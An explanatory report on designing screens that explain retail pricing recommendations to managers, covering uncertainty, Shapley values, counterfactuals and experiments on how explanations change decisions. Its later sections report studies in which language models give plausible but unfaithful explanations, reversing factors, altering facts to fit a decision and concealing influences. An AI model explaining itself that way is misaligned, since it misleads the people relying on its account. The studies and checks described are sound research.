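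Narrower, calibrated intervals may help. A calibrated 90% interval contains the true value about 90% of the time. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated simple intervals poorly because they were unclear, but found narrower, calibrated ones interpretable. The nurses gave opinions and did not use the intervals to make decisions, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would act on them.

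For a price recommendation, a band around each option's income would also show the wrong quantity, because the choice depends on the difference between the two incomes. If sales were 24% below forecast at both prices, the advantage of holding the price over cutting it would fall only from €4,000 to €3,040, because much of the error cancels out. Two wide, overlapping bands would make the decision look far more doubtful than it is.

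The coat screen therefore gives a range for the difference. Suppose 700 coats would sell at €80, and there is a 90% chance that between 810 and 990 would sell at €60. Each coat sold at €60 instead of going to liquidation adds €50 to the revenue from cutting the price. Holding the price would then bring in between €8,500 more and €500 less than cutting it. The screen could instead show this as a threshold, with holding better unless a cut would sell more than 980 coats. Managers can compare 980 with their own experience, which is hard to do with a shaded band, but this wording still needs testing with them.

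Confidence labels such as "high" or "low" take up less room but may do little to improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones, yet made no better decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A "low confidence" label on the coats helps only if the manager can supply information the system lacks, so the screen should state the specific gap, for example that the chain has not yet sold these coats at €60.

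### The system's track record

Managers judge a system by the errors they have seen, whether or not the screen shows a record. In the Irish part of Zara's pilot, staff overruled the model for one product group because its prices seemed too high. At the prices staff chose, the model's forecast overestimated that week's sales by 35%. Staff concluded that inflated forecasts were causing the high prices, and in the following weeks they used their own prices for that group whenever these differed from the model's. But the average error across Ireland was 24%, and in one week it reached 42%. A record of past forecasts could have shown staff that a 35% error, though unwelcome, was not extraordinary.

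Field evidence supports showing managers the system's past performance. In two field experiments, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2026, *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*) found that managers who order stock made better orders when told how the system had performed. Unfavourable information improved orders more than favourable information did. The researchers attribute the effect partly to managers following the system more and partly to their thinking harder about the order. Weaker managers gained most, and the information helped more with products that had low sales and uncertain demand. The experiments measured the quality of orders, which is better evidence for a design than a rise in adherence alone.

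A single accuracy figure may not be enough. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. They would have done much better by accepting every answer, if the AI had stayed as accurate as before. An overall percentage also doesn't show which answers to doubt.

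The chain cannot even calculate a percentage of that kind for prices, because it has no known correct markdown to check against. It can only compare forecast sales with actual sales at the price it charged. But the coat recommendation depends mainly on how customers respond to a cut, so a record of past cuts is more relevant. The screen might show that, across the last ten outerwear markdowns, the system predicted an average sales rise of 30% and the actual average was 26%, with the largest miss listed separately. These figures are a rough check, because weather and the time of year also affect sales before and after a cut, but a manager can compare them with the 40% rise that would make cutting worthwhile.

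### The deadline and the controls

Managers may accept a recommendation and still act at the wrong time. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on store ordering, found that managers constantly postponed orders when the system recommended placing one and rushed to order when it did not. This can happen when the screen shows a quantity but no date. The screen should state when the decision is due, what happens if nobody responds, and what the consequences of waiting would be.

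If the manager is right about the closing-down sale across the street, cutting the price of the coats now would bring in €50,000. Waiting a week and then cutting it would bring in about €49,170, roughly €830 less. A manager who sees that difference, and knows that a price cut cannot be undone, can reasonably wait for another week of sales figures.

If nobody answers by Monday noon, the price should stay where it is, even when the system recommends a cut, because a cut that nobody approved would be an automated decision.

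Accepting the recommended price and changing it should take about the same effort. The manager should be able to try another price, such as €70, and see the forecast before committing. The screen needs a separate "Correct the data" button, because overriding the price does not fix a wrong stock count. Rules about who may override a price and what they must record are separate from the layout.

The position of supporting information also matters. Rollwagen and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements while they considered suggested changes to a shift plan. When a short reason appeared under each suggestion, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions (a median of 23.7%, up from 18.8%) and a smaller share on the plan itself (63.5%, down from 71.2%). They accepted about the same number of suggestions with or without the reasons. Participants may have needed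 to check the plan less, or they may have read the reasons instead of checking. Putting the stock and sales figures next to the reason at least keeps the information needed for checking in view.

### How many decisions to show at once

A screen that works for one product may not work for a whole season's range. At the start of Zara's winter 2010 clearance, managers had more than 200 price categories to consider across 20 product groups. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in countries where Zara owned its stores, each extra price in a group raised the chance that a manager would depart from a recommendation by 2.6 percentage points. In franchise countries, each extra price lowered that chance by 1.5 points, though the evidence for this is weaker.

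Own-store managers seem to have simplified the job by merging prices, as they were used to doing. Franchise managers may have thought the system was meant for complicated cases. Franchise managers also worked separately, while own-store managers set prices together at headquarters and may have felt they had to prove themselves. These explanations are conjectures.

Both reactions are undesirable, since one group fell back on a rule that earned less and the other may have accepted prices without looking closely. A company also cannot assume that a long list is manageable because managers follow its recommendations more often.

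One remedy is to sort decisions by the money at stake, so that the coats, where the choice between the two prices involves €4,000, come well above a scarf where it involves €40. The manager could deal with the top ten individually and see a summary of the rest. But the ranking relies on the same forecasts as the recommendations, and a wrong stock count could push an important product to the bottom. Products with odd data or large recent errors should therefore go near the top whatever their estimated gain.

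Splitting the list too finely causes problems when decisions depend on one another. Zara didn't allow articles to be separated once they shared a price, so a manager needed to see the whole product group. The nurse-scheduling prototype showed six suggestions and let planners accept or decline each one, so they could keep the good suggestions when one was bad. But if a later suggestion depends on an earlier one, the system has to recalculate whenever the planner declines something.

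### Dashboard or conversation

All of this assumes a fixed screen, but a manager could instead ask a chatbot what to do about the coats. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compared the two approaches in a study of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to complete three tasks of increasing difficulty. Both tools used the same simulated factory data.

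| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Managers were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard on the easy task, finding the day with the lowest consumption. The time differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance. Neither interface was reliably more accurate overall, but the chatbot's advantage in accuracy shrank significantly from the easy task to the hard one. Managers also reported less mental effort with the chatbot, but that gap more than halved between the same two tasks. They were no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone.

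The study suggests that a chatbot makes it easier to find one fact, while a dashboard makes it easier to compare many because the figures stay in view. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so growing familiarity with the dashboard may account for part of the change. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a better model alone would not remove the need to remember figures from earlier answers.

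*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* recommends combining the two. For the coat decision, the action, the two prices, the €4,000 and the unsold coats should stay on the screen, and a question box beside them can handle requests such as "How many coats did we sell last week?" or "What if we cut to €70?" The forecasting model and the optimiser should calculate the answer to the second question, with the chatbot only passing on the request. The result should appear as a third option beside €80 and €60, so the manager can compare all three without scrolling back through a conversation.

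## How to produce an explanation of a recommendation

The coat screen has room for a one-line reason, and managers can ask for more in its question box. The system's calculation should depend on the question. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) matches users' questions to methods that can answer them, and the same can be done for managers' questions about the coats.

| Manager's question | Kind of explanation | Answer for the coats |
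|---|---|---|
| Why is the forecast 700? | Contributions of inputs | Cold weather adds 70 coats and advertising 30 |
| What would change the advice? | Counterfactual | A cut that sells more than 980 coats |
| Why not €60? | Contrast with another action | Cutting brings in €4,000 less |
| What happened before? | Similar past cases | Three similar cuts raised sales by 22%, 30% and 34% |
| What is our stock limit costing us? | Value of relaxing a constraint | Allowing 200 leftovers instead of 100 brings in €3,000 more |

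### What each input adds to a forecast

Suppose the forecasting model predicts sales of 600 coats at €80 in average conditions, 660 with cold weather alone, 620 with advertising alone and 700 with both. Weather and advertising together add 100 coats, but it isn't obvious how to divide these between them. If we add weather first, it accounts for 60 coats and advertising for 40. If we add advertising first, it accounts for 20 and weather for 80.

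A factor's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is its average contribution over all the possible orders of adding the factors. Weather gets (60 + 80) / 2 = 70 coats and advertising gets (40 + 20) / 2 = 30, which add up to the full 100. Weather gets more than the 60 it adds alone because 20 of the coats sell only when cold weather and advertising coincide, and the method splits those 20 equally between the two factors.

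For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [f(inputs before i, plus i) − f(inputs before i)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of adding the inputs, and f is the forecast with every input not yet added set to its average value. Two inputs require four forecasts, and 20 require more than a million. SHAP, the most popular software for calculating these values, therefore estimates them from a sample of orders. It also has a faster method for decision trees.

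These numbers describe the forecasting model. They don't prove that the adverts sold 30 coats, because the chain may have advertised in weeks when it expected good sales anyway.

They also don't explain why the chain should hold the price. Weather contributes most to the forecast, but it doesn't change the advice. In average weather with no advertising, the forecast at €80 would be 600 coats. If a cut to €60 still raised sales by 29%, holding the price would earn about €3,400 more.

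Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that in any system that turns a score into a decision, an input can contribute heavily to the score even though removing it would not change the decision. In one of their examples, three yes-or-no inputs produce a score of 22, and the system acts if the score is at least 1. The inputs' Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, but without the input with the value of 10, the score would be 2 and the system would still act.

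Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score removes that fault but leaves another. In the same example, the values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and both of the first two inputs would have to change to alter the decision. A different system, in which changing either one is enough, has the same values. A manager who sees "0.5 and 0.5" cannot tell whether one input or both would have to change.

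Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object more broadly to explaining black boxes after the fact. They argue that if a simple account matched the model completely, the model would not be a black box, so any such account must differ from the model or leave something out. This objection is fair for explanations of the forecast but weaker for explanations of the price recommendation, because the step from forecast to price is short enough to show in full.

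### What would change the advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different action. For example, the threshold suggested for the coat screen is that cutting the price to €60 brings in more than holding only if it sells more than 980 coats. If the cut sells Q coats, it brings in 60Q from sales and 10(1,000 − Q) from leftovers, or 10,000 + 50Q in total. That equals the €59,000 from holding when Q is 980.

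Cutting the price would also be the better choice if fewer than 643 coats would sell at €80 and the forecast at €60 stayed at 900, or if each leftover coat cost more than €10 to dispose of. The screen should use whichever change the manager can best judge. A shop manager may know how customers respond to a price cut, while someone in logistics may know what it costs to dispose of coats.

A system with hundreds of inputs needs a program to search for such changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs, E, that meets two conditions:

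C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ within E

Here C is the system's decision rule, I is the case, c is the action the system chose, and I′(E) is the case after resetting the inputs in E to a default such as the average. The conditions mean that resetting all the inputs in E changes the decision, but resetting only some of them doesn't. The second condition excludes irrelevant inputs. Cold weather and advertising fail the first condition for the coats because resetting both leaves the advice at "hold".

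The search first resets the inputs that move the score furthest towards a different decision, then resets more until the decision changes. It then checks whether resetting fewer inputs would also have changed the decision. For one refused loan, it found three separate explanations: the loan was larger than average, the applicant's income was below average, and the applicant's credit scores were below average.

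The shortest explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. For example, a warning about heart disease might disappear if the patient were not male, but the patient can't act on that. Designers can therefore assign a penalty to changing each input, so that the program looks first for changes that people can make or check. In the coat system, changing the month to September would get a high penalty.

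### Why not the price the manager expected

Liao and Varshney, drawing on research into how people explain things to one another, point out that a "why" question is often an implicit "why not" question. People ask why when something surprises them. A manager who asks why the system recommends holding the price probably expected a cut, and the answer depends on which cut the manager expected.

A manager who expected a price of €60 needs the comparison already on the screen, which shows that the cut would lose €4,000. If the manager expected €70 instead, the forecast at that price is 800 coats. Cutting the price to €70 would give up €10 on each of 700 coats, or €7,000, and gain €60 on each of 100 more, or €6,000, for a loss of only €1,000. A comparison with €60 would not show this manager that €70 was nearly right.

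The simplest way to find out what the manager expected is to let them enter it. If the company has a usual rule, the system can also use that. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) explains a recommendation by describing circumstances in which the usual decision would have been better. In its example, a system recommends one delivery route across downtown Los Angeles at midday, while the company normally uses another. The explanation is that the company's route would be better in the early morning.

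Forel and colleagues distinguish relative explanations, which describe circumstances in which the manager's choice beats the recommended one, from absolute explanations, which describe circumstances in which it is the best of all. The threshold of 980 coats is relative, because it compares only €60 and €80. If customers were keen enough to buy 985 coats at €60, they might buy 850 at €70. Cutting to €60 would then bring in €59,250, more than keeping the price at €80, but cutting to €70 would bring in €61,000. The screen should therefore describe 980 as the point where €60 overtakes €80, without implying that €60 is then the best price.

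### Similar past cases

Some systems choose an action by working out how well it would have done in past cases, giving more weight to the cases most like today's. Forel and colleagues write this as choosing the action z that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ(x) c(z, yᵢ)

where x describes today's situation, yᵢ is what happened in past case i, c is the cost that action z would have had in that case, and wᵢ is the weight. A nearest-neighbour method gives equal weight to a fixed number of the most similar cases and ignores the rest. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees, gives weight to past cases that end up on the same branches as today's.

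When a system bases its decision on similar past cases, showing those cases is a faithful explanation. Suppose a system uses the three most similar past markdowns to forecast the effect of cutting a coat's price. Those markdowns raised sales by 22%, 30% and 34%, so it forecasts their average, about 29%. None reached the 40% needed to justify a cut. A manager who sees the three cases can object that one was for a raincoat in a wet spring.

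If the forecast comes from another kind of model, a program can still find similar cases afterwards, but they only illustrate the forecast. The choice of cases depends on how someone defined "similar", and another definition might produce cases that support a different price. Such cases can still be useful. Liao and Varshney describe a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its explanation included the reoffending rate among people with a similar profile, which was only 60% and suggests the prediction was far from certain.

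Forel and colleagues prove that if the manager's choice would have done worse in every past case, no change of circumstances can make this kind of system prefer it. Counterfactuals drawn from past cases also can't include events missing from the records, such as a closing-down sale across the street. When no counterfactual can support a cut, the screen should state that a cut would have done worse in every past markdown in the records, and the manager can decide whether this season is different.

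### What a limit costs in an optimised plan

An optimiser often chooses many actions at once, and one that looks odd may result from a constraint elsewhere in the plan. A constraint is binding if it stops the plan from doing better. Suppose the replenishment van has room for 400 boxes, the plan fills it, and each box of scarves left behind would have earned €12. Room for one more box is then worth €12.

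This figure is called a shadow price or dual value. Most optimisers produce it automatically for linear problems, in which costs and limits are simple sums and quantities can take any value. It holds only for small changes. For example, another space on the van is worth less once all the scarves are loaded.

Shadow prices are unreliable for markdowns because prices move in steps. Suppose the chain limits the number of leftover coats and can charge only €80, €70 or €60.

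| Leftovers allowed | Best permitted price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €60 | €55,000 |
| 200 | €70 | €58,000 |
| 300 | €80 | €59,000 |

Raising the limit from 100 to 150 gains nothing, because none of the three prices becomes available as a result. Raising it to 200 gains €3,000. The gain can't be expressed as a single value per coat, so the system has to change the limit, run the optimiser again and compare the totals.

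*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat system that explains optimised plans. The system uses dual values where they are valid and otherwise asks the user for a specific change to test. To answer a "why not" question, it adds a constraint that forces the alternative into the plan and solves the problem again. In one example, requiring a plant to build a boiler or a furnace raised the lowest possible cost from $0.673 million to $1.329 million.

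When no plan satisfies every constraint, the useful explanation is the smallest group of conflicting constraints and the smallest change that would resolve the conflict. If the chain allows at most 50 leftover coats and no price below €60, those two rules conflict, because a price of €60 leaves 100 coats unsold. The chain must accept 50 more leftovers or a lower price.

Plans can have counterfactual explanations too. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a district without a facility, which would have got one if its population had been 10% higher. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, 2024) found that one type of counterfactual explanation takes about as long to compute as solving the original linear problem. Where the plan involves whole numbers or yes-or-no choices, the most general version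 requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025). Forcing the alternative into the plan and solving again is often more practical.

### Language models that write up a calculation

A language model can put any of these results into words, and it can also translate the manager's question into code. In the Microsoft system for server deliveries, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had the language model turn a planner's question into a small change to the optimiser's code. The optimiser then calculated a new plan, and the language model wrote the answer. With GPT-4, the system was about 90% accurate.

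Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 optimisation problems. Using OpenAI's o3, it answered 88.9% correctly. It did worst on "why not" questions, at 78.4%, because it had to write the extra constraint itself, while for other types it used ready-made functions. When the researchers removed the functions and left the model to write all the code, accuracy on questions about sensitivity to small changes fell from 94.4% to zero.

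Newer models write better code, but 65% of o3's errors were in logic, such as a constraint that ran but didn't represent what the user meant. The system's reply should therefore restate the alternative that was tested, for example "cutting to €60 in all shops from this Monday".

A written explanation may misreport the calculation behind it, even when that calculation is right. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP values behind each of 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion and education. They then checked whether the models' text correctly reported the inputs' values, the direction of their effects and their order of importance.

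| Language model | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most errors of direction were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, where the text presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always helped an employee, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. It also changed facts to fit the decision, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had received few.

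These errors affected some groups more than others. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input for 37% of women and 70% of men. These differences in accuracy between groups did not appear with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. A company that needs thousands of explanations a night may still prefer a small, cheap model, but it should know that the explanations can be less accurate, especially for some groups.

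A language model can misreport the factors behind a decision even when it is given them and clearly told to explain them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a small language model the main factors behind a loan decision, with the direction of each, and told it to explain them. The explanation omitted by far the largest factor, the size of the loan ($92,000, a full year of the applicant's income), and reversed the direction of three others. It was still fluent enough to pass a casual reading. This is a single case with a weak model, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

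A language model's explanation can also be right by luck, when its general knowledge happens to match the calculation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tested this by removing the input that best fitted a language model's expectations and retraining the underlying system without it. The faithfulness of a plain language model's explanations fell from 0.74 to 0.60, on a scale where random explanations score 0.5. A method that verified each claim scored 0.70 before the change and 0.71 after it. A writer model that attributes coat sales to cold weather by default could therefore score well in a test on ordinary coat data.

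### A language model's account of its own reasoning

The problem is harder when a language model chooses the price itself and then explains why, because there is no separate calculation to compare with the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how sensible it seems to people, and notes that a persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model decided.

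Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations on subjects such as heart disease and staff leaving their jobs. Other models then predicted each decision in a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is

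(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of errors that explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Models' explanations of their own decisions also helped more than other models' explanations of those decisions, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning.

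The explanations were informative, but even the best left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer model predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

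An explanation may also leave out something that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such factors in seven language models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. It found effects of race and gender, and also of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and how formally someone wrote. A model that ranks suppliers could similarly favour those who write formal emails, but explain its ranking only by price and delivery times.

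It is difficult to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, and that the same question can produce different decisions and explanations on different runs. Mayne and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. Their own measure is an improvement, but it gives an average for a model and can't certify an individual explanation.

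For prices and orders, a company can avoid most of this difficulty by leaving the calculation to the forecasting model and the optimiser, as with the question box. If a language model must make the decision itself, the screen should label its reasons as the model's own account. The company can also change a factor the model cited, run the case several times and see whether the decisions shift.

### Checking the text against the calculation

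When there is a calculation, a program can check the text before a manager sees it. The procedure below combines checks from several of these studies with a test of the recommended action.

1. **Save the calculation.** For the coats, the record holds the inputs, the forecast at each price, the value of leftovers, both totals and any binding constraint.
2. **Write from the record.** Give the language model only these facts. It can leave blanks for the figures, which ordinary code then fills in.
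3. **List the claims.** A second language model, which has not seen the record, lists every number and cause in the text, with the direction of each effect. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a model from a different company for this, and it made no mistakes on 94 of the 100 texts they checked by hand.
4. **Check the numbers.** Each must match the record or follow from it, as €4,000 follows from €59,000 minus €55,000. The label must match as well, so "900 coats at €80" fails.
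5. **Check the causes.** Pratama and Tseng propose three tests: every cause in the text must be in the record, its direction must be right, and the text must include the most important one.
6. **Test causes of the action.** Reset each cause that the text gives for the recommendation and run the system again. Resetting the weather leaves the advice at "hold", so weather can explain the forecast but not the advice. Raising sales at €60 above 980 reverses the advice, so the response to the cut passes.
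7. **Correct or replace.** The program can send specific errors back to the writer model, as in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026). If the new text also fails, the screen should show a fixed template with the right figures.

The test in step 6 can reject a valid cause when two inputs are each enough to produce the same advice, because resetting only one of them doesn't change the advice. In that case the program should reset them together.

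The company should also test the whole system with calculations that defy common sense. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, compared explanations of its trained model with explanations of a version with random settings. The explanations differed greatly, which is evidence that the writer model was using the figures it received. The company could supply a made-up record in which cold weather reduces coat sales. If the text still gives cold weather as a reason for higher coat sales, the writer model is not using the record.

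Many recommendations can be explained without a language model. The coat explanation has the same form every week, so a template with five or six blanks is enough, and it avoids the risk of an invented cause. A language model is more useful for the question box, where managers' questions vary.

### Two explanations of the coat advice

| Faithful | Plausible but unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Hold at €80 this week. We expect to sell 700 coats at €80 or 900 at €60. A cut would gain €10,000 from extra sales but lose €14,000 on coats that would sell anyway. Cutting wins only if it sells more than 980 coats. | Hold at €80 this week. Cold weather and our advertising have lifted expected sales to 700 coats. With demand this strong, customers will pay full price, and a cut would damage the brand. |

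The faithful version leaves out how the model arrived at 700 and 900, which a manager can look up separately. Keeping the calculation off the main screen may also make managers more likely to follow the advice. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, reports an ordering experiment in which people followed the system less when they saw step by step how it calculated its advice.

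The unfaithful version gives the wrong reasons for holding the price. Its only sales figure is correct, and weather and advertising did raise the forecast, but the brand plays no part in the calculation, and the explanation omits how customers would respond to a cut. A manager who believed this explanation might cut the price as soon as the weather turned mild. The forecast at €80 would then be 620 coats, and a cut that still raised sales by 29% would cost the chain about €3,500.

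## What explanations do to people's decisions

An explanation can match the system's calculation exactly and still lead managers to worse decisions, because its effect depends on what they do after reading it. To measure that effect, an experiment needs a group that sees the recommendation without the explanation. Suppose managers price 60 out of 100 products correctly on their own, 70 when they see a recommendation, and 68 when they also see the explanation. A company that compared only the first and last groups would conclude that the explanation added eight correct prices, when adding it to the recommendation reduced the number from 70 to 68.

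### Written reasons at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that tackle social problems, hosted a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to pass or reject 48 real entries to a health equity competition. One group had no AI help, one saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and one saw the recommendation with written reasons for it. A panel of four experts provided the benchmark for correct decisions.

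Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the latest version of the research, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made evaluators more willing to follow the AI, especially when it advised rejection. Evaluators therefore passed fewer entries that the panel would have rejected (Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, 2026), but they also rejected substantially more that it would have passed.

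Neither account gives separate rates for wrongly passing and wrongly rejecting entries, and a single accuracy figure could hide a shift from one error to the other. Suppose evaluators wrongly pass 15 of 100 entries and wrongly reject 8. If written reasons swap those two numbers, evaluators still get 77 entries right, but the competition loses seven more good projects. The organizers will probably never notice, because nobody sees how a rejected project would have turned out.

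Adherence rates could also hide the problem. Okoone reports that evaluators in both AI groups agreed with the AI's verdict about 75% of the time, while unaided evaluators reached the same verdict 54% of the time. So most of the agreement a company would count as adherence would have happened anyway, and the advice changed roughly one decision in five. Adherence was also similar in the two AI groups, although one made better decisions than the other.

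Wright quotes the researchers as saying that the reasons work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". GPT-4's reasons were not a record of any calculation, so evaluators could check the verdict only by going back to the entry itself, and a fluent paragraph made that seem less necessary.

### How the conclusion changed

Earlier versions were more favorable to written reasons. In 2024, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without AI help. On subjective criteria, they followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the 2024 research, treated this as a strength and called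 the version with reasons "particularly effective". However, the 12-point difference measures how often evaluators followed the recommendations, not how accurate their decisions were.

The next version replaced the optimistic title with *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). It found that people given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, made better decisions than unaided people, but that adding reasons did not improve decisions further. It also found signs that reasons led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential. In the 2026 version, the group given reasons no longer did better than unaided people.

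All the versions describe 228 evaluators and 48 entries, so the change probably reflects a new analysis rather than new data. The two later versions agree that giving reasons made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendation alone did. It is less certain whether the reasons cancelled the benefit of having AI at all, because the researchers' answer has changed.

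### Car prices and abandoned correct answers

The explanations at MIT Solve were loose arguments. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested explanations drawn from the model's calculation. The researchers asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer, calculated with SHAP. The AI was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it produce clear errors.

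Researchers counted how often people replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one, and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the AI's correct one. The first count measures overreliance in its narrower sense.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had two opposing effects. People who found the AI transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer. But they also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held those views gave up more correct answers. No comparable effects appeared for mistakes that the AI could have corrected.

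The experiment gives stronger evidence that explanations can have opposing effects than it does for why, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the 12 judgements, and participants who had just followed the AI several times may have said they trusted it in order to justify their choices. Participants also needed no knowledge of cars and received no feedback on their answers.

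The finding about responsibility still deserves companies' attention. Suppose a manager knows about the closing-down sale across the street and has rightly decided to cut the coats to €60. The screen then attributes 70 of the forecast sales to weather and 30 to advertising. Neither number has anything to do with the closing-down sale, but such a precise breakdown may lead the manager to believe that the system has accounted for everything and will be responsible for any mistake.

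### Explanations that lead to more overrides

Allocators at Tapestry overruled a model more because they could see how it worked, so explanations don't always make people more likely to follow a recommendation. An explanation can also give people something to object to, and even a fair objection may not improve the decision.

Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from people's biographies whether they were teachers or professors. Its explanations highlighted either relevant words, such as "research", or words that revealed gender, such as "he" or "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw the gendered words, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. An explanation that exposes a dubious input gives a manager a good reason to complain about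 the system, but doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

Explanations may also do little to persuade a manager who finds the advice surprising. *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, a laboratory study listed by the business school INSEAD, gave people recommendations about online rentals. They followed a surprising recommendation less when it looked like a loss than when it looked like a gain, though this difference was smaller when the adviser was an AI rather than a human. Being able to ask for an explanation had only a limited effect on how much people followed the recommendations.

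The advice to hold the coats at €80 is this kind of surprise for a manager who watches stock, because it leaves 200 more coats unsold. A better-written reason may not persuade that manager. But the study measured whether people followed the advice, not whether they made good decisions, so it is not evidence that more persuasion would be desirable.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

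Medical experiments can separate good advice from bad more clearly than business ones, because each case has a known answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw one of three kinds of explanation. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

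| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Reasons written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the prediction alone, each kind of explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect in both cases, raising accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Among 100 people judging 12 photographs each, that is about 48 more correct answers and 13 fewer, respectively. Average accuracy was therefore higher with written reasons than without them, although the differences in overall accuracy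 between the four groups could be due to chance.

But on these figures, written reasons do net harm if a correct answer lost to bad advice matters more than about 3.7 times as much as a correct answer gained from good advice. A missed cancer could easily matter that much, and so could an irreversible price cut across a whole chain. The calculation assumes the AI is right five times out of six. If it is right less often, the reasons become harmful at a lower ratio.

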